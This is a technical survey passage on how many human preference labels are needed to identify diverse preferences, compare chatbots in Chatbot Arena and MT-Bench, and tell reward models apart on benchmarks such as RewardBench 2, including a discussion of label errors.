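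| What each person does | Indifferent world | Split world | People needed for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the pair once | first answer wins 50% | first answer wins 50% | no number is enough |
| Compares the pair twice | answers match 50% | answers match 79% | 28 |
| Picks the best of three | third answer wins 33% | third answer wins 24% | about 280 |
| Ranks all three | third answer is in the middle 33% | third answer is in the middle 51% | about 80 |

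The general theorem comes from economics. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, studied consumers who choose among several products and weigh the products' features differently. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the result for preference data. One choice per person, from infinitely many people, determines the whole distribution of weights under four conditions:

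- Each person chooses from at least three answers.
- The answers' features vary over an open region that includes zero. Fox and colleagues need only this local variation, whereas related proofs relied on features with a very wide range.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the answers they see.
- The moments of the distribution (the averages of the weights' powers) are finite and don't grow too quickly. This is called the Carleman condition, and normal distributions satisfy it.

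The third condition can fail when people write their own prompts, since someone's interests affect both what they ask and what they like.

The theorem also gives no sample size. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and each person made one choice. Their algorithm alternates between guessing each person's type and training a language model for each type. When people chose among three options instead of two, its accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% on both opposite types, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% on the third. Models trained with the true types and plenty of data reached 76.0% and 77.3% on the opposite types, so most of the gap remained.

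Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a similar result for rewards that follow a joint normal distribution across people. Pairwise win rates can't determine whether people who like one answer also tend to like another, but best-of-three choices determine all these correlations, apart from an overall shift and scale that no choice data can determine.

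Developers who want to keep using pairs need several from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights can be calculated from their win probabilities on pairs whose feature differences span all d features, so the number of distinct pairs needed per person grows with d. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that, in a related linear model, two comparisons per person, or one graded comparison, are enough to recover the distribution of weights across a large population without recovering any one person's weights.

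### Equal win rates, unequal welfare

One comparison per person can also hide which answer is better for the population as a whole. If everyone's reward for the first answer is 0.196 higher than for the second, the first wins 54.9% of comparisons. It also wins 54.9% if 75% of people prefer it by 1 and 25% prefer the second by 6, but in that case the second answer's average reward is higher by 0.75.

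Strong preferences count for too little because the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns gaps into win probabilities, flattens when the gaps are large. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the same problem can arise with any such curve that isn't a straight line. *The Sign Estimator* also finds that standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

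Ge and colleagues nevertheless prove that, in their linear model, one comparison per person is enough to select the answer with the highest average reward. They do this by pooling information across many pairs. Pooling can work under the Bradley–Terry model because the win probability changes almost linearly with the reward gap when the gap is small. Win rates on pairs that barely differ can therefore be used to estimate people's average weights, which then predict the average gap on any other pair. This method requires a great many labels and depends on the rewards actually being linear.

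Asking each person the same question twice helps distinguish the uniform population from the divided one, because a person's two answers match 50% of the time in the uniform population and 70% in the divided one. The bound on the number of people needed is about 20. But repeated questions give little information about how strongly the minority feels. If the minority's gap were 10 instead of 6, the average advantage of the first answer would fall from -0.75 to -1.75, while the match rate would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

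Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on how much welfare a developer can lose this way, for rewards between 0 and 1 and annotators with precision β. The loss is measured as the ratio of the highest achievable average reward to the average reward of the chosen policy. If each annotator gives one comparison, then for every method there is some population for which this ratio is at least about β/2, when β is large. At a precision of 20, the ratio would be at least about ten. Bradley–Terry training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model does worse, with a worst-case ratio between about β and a constant times β².

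A simple calculation also gives the factor β/2. A person whose gap is a tiny amount t moves the win rate away from one half by βt/4, or β/4 per unit of reward. A person with the largest possible gap, 1, moves it by at most 1/2. Per unit of reward, the weak preference has β/2 times as much influence. Adding more people doesn't correct this, because the imbalance is present even in the exact win rates.

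### Which target, and which models to separate

Researchers disagree about what to aim for when people want different things. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that a single language model should maximise the average reward across types of user, and that this requires extra information about annotators. One objection is that labels can't show whether a group has larger reward gaps or just answers more precisely, so a more precise group gets larger fitted gaps even if it cares no more than others.

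Standard training doesn't maximise the average reward either. With unlimited labels and a separate, unconstrained score for each answer, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often an answer beats a random alternative from the pool. Halpern and colleagues explain that this favours compromises that few people object to, while critics reply that it rewards blandness. The ranking also depends on the pool, so adding paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of others.

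Developers who replace the labels on each pair with the majority verdict get a different rule, which ranks answers by the number of pairs they win. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even if each person's preferences are consistent. Nash learning from human feedback handles this by training a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, mixing several answers if necessary. It ignores strength of preference, yet it achieves the β/2 limit, so no method that uses only one comparison per person has a better worst-case guarantee for average reward.

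A developer can also train separate models for groups or individuals. The choice of target determines which explanations of the labels the developer has to tell apart:

| Target | Choice in the 75–25 population | What the tester must separate | Labels that can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of labels | first answer | win rates above and below 50% | one comparison per person |
| Borda score | first answer, if there are only two | different average win rates against the pool | one comparison per person, with pairs drawn from the pool |
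| Average reward | second answer | a weak majority and a strong minority | repeats, choices among three, or stated strength |
| Separate models | each group's favourite | indifference and a lasting split | several labels per person, or known groups |

For the majority target, the decision is the same in the indifferent and split worlds, so we don't need to tell them apart. About 280 single labels are enough to establish that the first answer's 54.9% share is a majority. We do need to distinguish the two worlds if the target is separate models.

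If each group has its own reward model, the total number of labels needed also depends on the size of each group. If a minority makes up 5% of annotators and the developer knows who belongs to it, collecting 271 labels from the minority takes about 5,400 labels in total. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) shows the effect of group size in a test on film reviews, where the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. An existing method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a reward model for each group and then maximises the reward of the worst-off group. It came close to serving both groups equally only once the minority made up about 20% of the population.

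Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn a set of shared traits from everyone's labels and give each group its own weights on those traits. This raised the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. But two candidate reward models that differ only in the minority's weights predict the same labels for the majority. Once the traits are known, only the minority's labels can tell these candidates apart, so the 5% group still has to supply 271 labels at a gap of 0.2.

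More labels can't identify the worst-off group, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the labels but can change which group has the lowest reward. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how far its reward falls short of what its own best model would give it, so the constant cancels out. In their simulation of survey respondents from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training on everyone's labels together.

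Even lasting disagreement doesn't always justify separate models. Saravanan and colleagues point out that it can come from different readings of the task as well as from different values. If half of the annotators think "better" means shorter and the other half think it means more thorough, clearer instructions may remove the disagreement.

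## Chatbot votes and preference benchmarks

Most of the counts so far assume a margin, often 5 or 10 percentage points. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) measured margins in four public collections of human preferences. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website enter any prompt, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. In MT-Bench, people compare chatbots on a fixed set of structured tasks. Pick-a-Pic contains comparisons of generated images, and BigCodeArena of generated programs that voters can run.

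Lee's main margins are for pairs of chatbots, so they show how far one chatbot's share of wins over all prompts lies from one half. Detecting that people have any preference between the two takes about

n = 2.63/m²

judgments. This gives a 5% chance of finding a preference that doesn't exist and a 90% chance of finding one that does. Lee calls a pair a near tie if its margin is at most 0.10.

| Data | Near ties | Median margin of near ties | Judgments needed at that margin |
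|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 6 of 34 chatbot pairs (17.6%) | 0.072 | 506 |
| MT-Bench | 3 of 15 chatbot pairs (20%) | 0.037 | 1,878 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 710 of 5,016 comparisons (14.2%) | 0.045 | about 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) | 0.049 | about 1,100 |

Lee gives 1,600 judgments for images and 1,364 for code, which fit a 95% chance of detection better than the stated 90%. Lee also writes that the 17.6% of Arena pairs need at least 500 judgments, but 500 is the number needed at their median margin, and a margin of 0.10 takes 263.

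Most pairs are much easier to tell apart. The median margin is 0.321 in Arena and 0.285 in MT-Bench, and detecting margins of that size takes 26 and 32 judgments. A quarter of the pairs have margins below 0.190 in Arena and 0.187 in MT-Bench, and need at least 73 and 75 judgments. A tenth have margins below 0.082 and 0.047, and need at least 395 and 1,175. These tail figures are imprecise because there are so few pairs. The 95% range for Arena's 10th percentile is 0.057 to 0.186, which corresponds to between about 810 and 76 judgments.

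The percentages for images and code are hard to compare with the others. Lee required at least 200 votes per pair for Arena but only ten for these two collections. If people prefer one image 70% of the time, ten votes will split 6–4, 5–5 or 4–6 about a third of the time, making the pair look like a near tie.

Lee's rule counts only decisive votes, meaning those that aren't ties. Ties made up 31% of the Arena votes that Xing analysed. At that rate, collecting the 1,051 decisive votes needed for a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,520 votes in total. Lee argues that including ties can't make a preference easier to detect. But ties can help separate two reward models that predict different tie rates, for example when they agree on which answer is better but disagree about how close the answers are.

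### Which pairs get enough votes

Lee attributes the large median margins in Arena to selection, because pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes. A developer testing a small improvement may therefore face a smaller margin than most of these pairs. Near ties don't turn into clear wins as votes accumulate. Among pairs with 50 early votes and eventually at least 200, the rank correlation between early and final margins was 0.93.

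The quantiles above show smaller margins in MT-Bench than in Arena at every point, although Lee concludes that curated tasks such as MT-Bench produce larger margins than open-ended prompts. A separate comparison at equal numbers of votes does favour MT-Bench, though it seems to include Arena pairs with fewer votes. Lee attributes this advantage to win rates varying 1.5 times as much between prompts in Arena. However, almost every Arena prompt has only one vote per chatbot pair, so its win rate is 0 or 1, and the variation between prompts includes all the randomness of individual votes.

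Lee's check for dependence between votes found almost none within prompts, but the check is also limited by having one vote per prompt. It can't detect dependence caused by one person voting many times. Even slight dependence matters when two models are nearly tied. If every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.001, even an unlimited number of votes can't provide more information than 1,000 independent ones, which is too few to detect a margin of 0.05.

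### Spreading votes across kinds of prompt

If the margin is the same for every kind of prompt, each vote provides the same amount of information, so a developer can't save votes by concentrating them on particular kinds.

Lee proves a more general limit for a tester who doesn't know where the difference lies. Suppose the average squared margin, with each kind of prompt weighted by its frequency, is at least M. However the tester allocates n votes, there is some pattern of margins for which the two error probabilities add up to at least ½exp(-CnM), where C is a constant. In the proof, the whole difference lies in the kind of prompt that receives the fewest votes relative to its frequency. Allocating votes in proportion to frequency leaves no kind underrepresented, so no other allocation has a better worst case, up to constants.

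This worst case assumes that the difference is concentrated in one kind of prompt and that an adversary can respond to the allocation, which real prompts don't do. It can also require impossible margins. If M is 0.01 and the neglected kind makes up 1% of prompts, the margin there would have to be 1, but a margin can't exceed 0.5.

When the difference is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, Lee's two-stage method can reduce the number of votes needed. It first collects a few votes on every kind of prompt, then spends the remaining votes on the 10–30% of kinds with the largest estimated margins. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of prompt, and one has a margin of 0.25 while the rest have none. Pooling all prompts reduces the margin to 0.025, which takes about 4,200 votes to detect. The two-stage method could use 24 votes on each kind and keep the top three. If the kind with the 0.25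 margin is among them, about 380 more votes are enough, for a total of about 620.

Lee tested the method by resampling existing votes. It didn't improve the average chance of detection in Arena, where Lee grouped prompts into broad categories such as language. In MT-Bench, it raised the average chance from 6.7% to 8.1%, and most of the gain came from a few of the 15 pairs. A preference found this way applies only to the prompts the method kept.

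Under Lee's matching upper bound, enough total KL divergence makes detection possible, but the test uses the true margin of each vote. With one vote per prompt, a tester who doesn't know the margins can't detect a difference that cancels out, such as a lead of 0.2 on half of the prompts and an equal deficit on the other half.

### Any preference, or two named models

Lee's rule is for distinguishing a margin of m from no preference, while the two-point argument in the opposite-verdict case is for distinguishing a margin of m in one direction from the same margin in the other. The possibilities in the second case are twice as far apart, so distinguishing them takes about a quarter as many votes. At a margin of 0.05, Lee's test needs about 1,050 votes, and the majority vote between two named models needs 271. The error levels also differ, but this accounts for very little of the gap.

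Testing whether people prefer one chatbot therefore doesn't show whether the same votes can separate two reward models, even if the test is conclusive. Suppose reward model A predicts that the first chatbot wins 65% of comparisons and B predicts 55%. Both models predict that people prefer the first chatbot, so confirming that preference supports neither model over the other. Telling a 65% win rate from a 55% one takes about 260 votes.

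### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Votes can also test whether any set of scores explains people's choices. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing started with 57,477 Arena comparisons, removed ties and kept pairs of chatbots with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. If one score per chatbot explained the choices, the log-odds around every cycle of comparisons would sum to zero.

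Xing measured the cyclic share, the fraction of the squared log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce, at 4.2%. Sampling noise creates some cycles even if the Bradley–Terry model is true, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates. About 0.0013 bits remained after correcting for noise, so the misfit in these data is real but small. At the corrected rate, a tester who knew both the true win rates and the best-fitting model would need about 5,900 votes to tell them apart with an error of 5%.

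The result held when Xing required at least 50 or 200 votes per pair (p = 0.046 and 0.008). The result weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side, and was no longer significant when sparsely compared pairs were also included. The excess was largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematical ones, but there were too few votes to compare the two reliably.

Xing warns that pooling votes across prompts and people can by itself produce cycles, and that the platform chose which chatbots to compare. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of prompt. One reward model gives the answers of chatbots X, Y and Z scores of 3, 2 and 1 on the first kind, 1, 3 and 2 on the second, and 2, 1 and 3 on the third. Annotators who always choose the higher-scoring answer then prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each on two-thirds of prompts. The pooled votes form a cycle even though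 a single reward model explains every vote. Xing's test is therefore evidence against giving each chatbot a single score, but not necessarily against giving each answer a single score.

### Two reward models on the same labels

Developers often compare trained reward models by accuracy, which is how often a model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. When two models rank a pair the same way, both are right or both are wrong, so only pairs they rank differently affect the comparison. A likelihood-ratio test, unlike accuracy, can also use pairs ranked the same way if the models predict different win rates for them.

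Suppose two reward models rank 10% of pairs differently and people agree with the first model on 60% of those. The first model's accuracy is then two percentage points higher. Picking the better model by majority vote on the disputed pairs, with a 5% chance of error, takes about 65 of them, so the test set needs about 650 pairs. In general, if the models rank a share s of pairs differently and their accuracies differ by a, the test set needs about 2.7s/a² pairs.

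Published comparisons usually test instead whether the two models are equally accurate. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in AI answers, uses McNemar's test. This test takes the difference between the two models' wins on disputed pairs, subtracts one, squares the result and divides by the number of disputed pairs. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 65 disputed pairs split 39–26, a 60–40 ratio, the value is 2.2, which is not significant.

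Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of pairs that this test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

n = 7.85(s - a²)/a².

For the two models in the example, that is about 1,950 pairs, three times as many as it takes to name the better one. Kotawala also describes a common mistake that halves the calculated number of pairs. Researchers take a sample size for two independent groups but apply the correction for paired data to only one group's variance.

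### How often reward models disagree

Rankings of single items suggest that reward models often disagree. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score things, people and concepts as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The average Kendall correlation between two models' rankings was 0.55, which means that, without ties, they ordered about 22% of item pairs differently. The average correlation between the models' rankings and people's was only 0.29.

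*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) reports a similar rate for longer answers. Two general language models scored revised pieces of writing using the same rubric, and they disagreed on 22.1% of the pairs where both had a preference.

The more accurate two reward models are, the less often they can disagree. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best models agree with 94% of the labels on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Two models at that level can disagree on at most 12% of pairs, and only if they never make the same mistake. The best models score 84% on its successor, RewardBench 2, which raises the limit to 32%.

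### What benchmark sizes can support

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six subsets of 102 to 495 prompts each. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so the small subsets add more noise than their share of prompts would suggest. If two reward models disagree equally often in every subset, this average is only as precise as one taken over about 1,290 equally weighted prompts.

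Other benchmarks have similar sizes. *EnGRICH* (2026) lists 2,480 pairs in LitBench. It shows each pair to a model in both orders, which gives 4,960 predictions but no additional human labels. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists 1,327 prompts in RM-Bench, each with three good and three bad answers. These form nine pairs per prompt, or 11,943 in total, but pairs from the same prompt are not independent.

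*DualEval* (2026) compares a proprietary reward model with a public one on much smaller sets of human votes. The table shows the smallest accuracy difference, in percentage points, that each of several test sets can support if the models differ on 20% of items.

| Test set | Items | To name the better model, 5% error | To detect a difference, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 160 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
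| *DualEval*, general prompts | 376 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| *LegalRewardBench* | 1,331 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| RewardBench 2, overall score | 1,865 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| LitBench | 2,480 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The top 21 scores on Malik and colleagues' leaderboard range from 84.1 to 72.5. The largest gap between neighbours is 2.0 points, between first and second place, and most are below one point. All the gaps are smaller than the 3.5-point threshold, and they would still be too small if neighbouring models differed on only 10% of prompts, which would lower the threshold to about 2.5 points. The leaderboard can separate the first model from the tenth, which is 7.6 points behind, but not the ninth from the tenth, which have the same score. Testing all 20 neighbouring pairs while keeping the overall chance of a false finding at 5% would nearly double the number of prompts needed.

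The differences in *DualEval* are larger. The proprietary model leads by 16.6 points on 195 coding pairs, 16.7 on 120 mathematics pairs and 14.6 on 376 general pairs. These leads are significant even in the least favourable case, where the two models never misrank the same pair. The six-point lead on 200 miscellaneous pairs is significant only if the models rank fewer than about 19% of those pairs differently, and the published accuracies don't show whether they do.

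Kotawala found the same pattern in tests of language models with right and wrong answers. Among 40 comparisons on an older public leaderboard, the test sets were too small to resolve any of the seven differences of two points or less, but large enough to resolve all 23 differences above five points. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to resolve, or six after accounting for similar results within a subject. The same adjustment raised the number of questions needed for one pair of models from 432 to 13,621, because the difference between them came mainly from a few subjects. A reward model that is better only at coding can cause the same problem in a mixed benchmark.

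More test items don't always help when an AI judge gives each answer a score. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimates that the smallest differences such benchmarks can detect range from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28. All 17 published improvements on MT-Bench were too small for that benchmark to detect. Some error comes from a judge's lasting preference for particular systems, which doesn't average out over items. Asking the judge which of two answers is better, in both orders, removed almost all of that error.

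### Wrong labels in benchmarks

The calculations above treat benchmark labels as correct. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for label errors by comparing the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. For each item, they checked whether stronger models were less likely to agree with the label, which would make the label suspect.

The method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items, or 5%. It flagged 32% of the hardest chat subset of RM-Bench and 21% of RewardBench 2's subset on precise instructions. An AI system that reviewed the items judged 81% of the flagged ones to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. One common cause of bad labels was a mechanical rule, such as always marking a very short answer as better than a detailed one with an inserted error, even if the missing detail matters more than the error. The method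 can also flag a correct label if strong models share a mistake.

The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads RewardBench 2 by two points, agreed with the flagged labels on 78% of items, compared with 38% for its peers. About 10% of the labels that Land and Bikel examined in RewardBench 2 are flagged. If the same rates apply there, agreeing with them so often would raise the model's score by nearly four points. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may overlap with the benchmarks or that its developers may have tuned it to them, but they can't tell which from its answers.

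The same model came last of ten in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, which compares reward models on the pairs they disagree about most. Each of the 45 combinations of two models was tested on ten such pairs. The judge agreed with the last-place model on only 24.9% of its pairs, compared with 91.6% for the top model. Ten pairs are enough to identify the better of two models with a 5% error rate if the judge prefers the better model's choice at least 75% of the time. But the judge was an AI model, and the most extreme disagreements may not resemble the pairs that matter in ordinary use.

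Other evidence suggests that labels are better than this. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students each relabelled 50 items from the original RewardBench that the study's ten best models most often got wrong. Their majority verdict matched the original label on 98% of these items. However, the models may have been too weak for their mistakes to reveal bad labels.

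When people who check labels influence one another, their agreement can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators checking AI-generated labels agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, so the second figure can't be used this way.

Randomly flipping 10% of the labels on disputed pairs raises the number of pairs needed in the earlier example from 650 to about 1,030. Errors that favour one model do more damage. When two models differ on 10% of pairs and people side with the first on 60% of those, wrong labels on 1% of all pairs can erase its lead if they all favour the second. A developer can find such errors by having people recheck only the disputed pairs, about 187 in a benchmark of 1,865.
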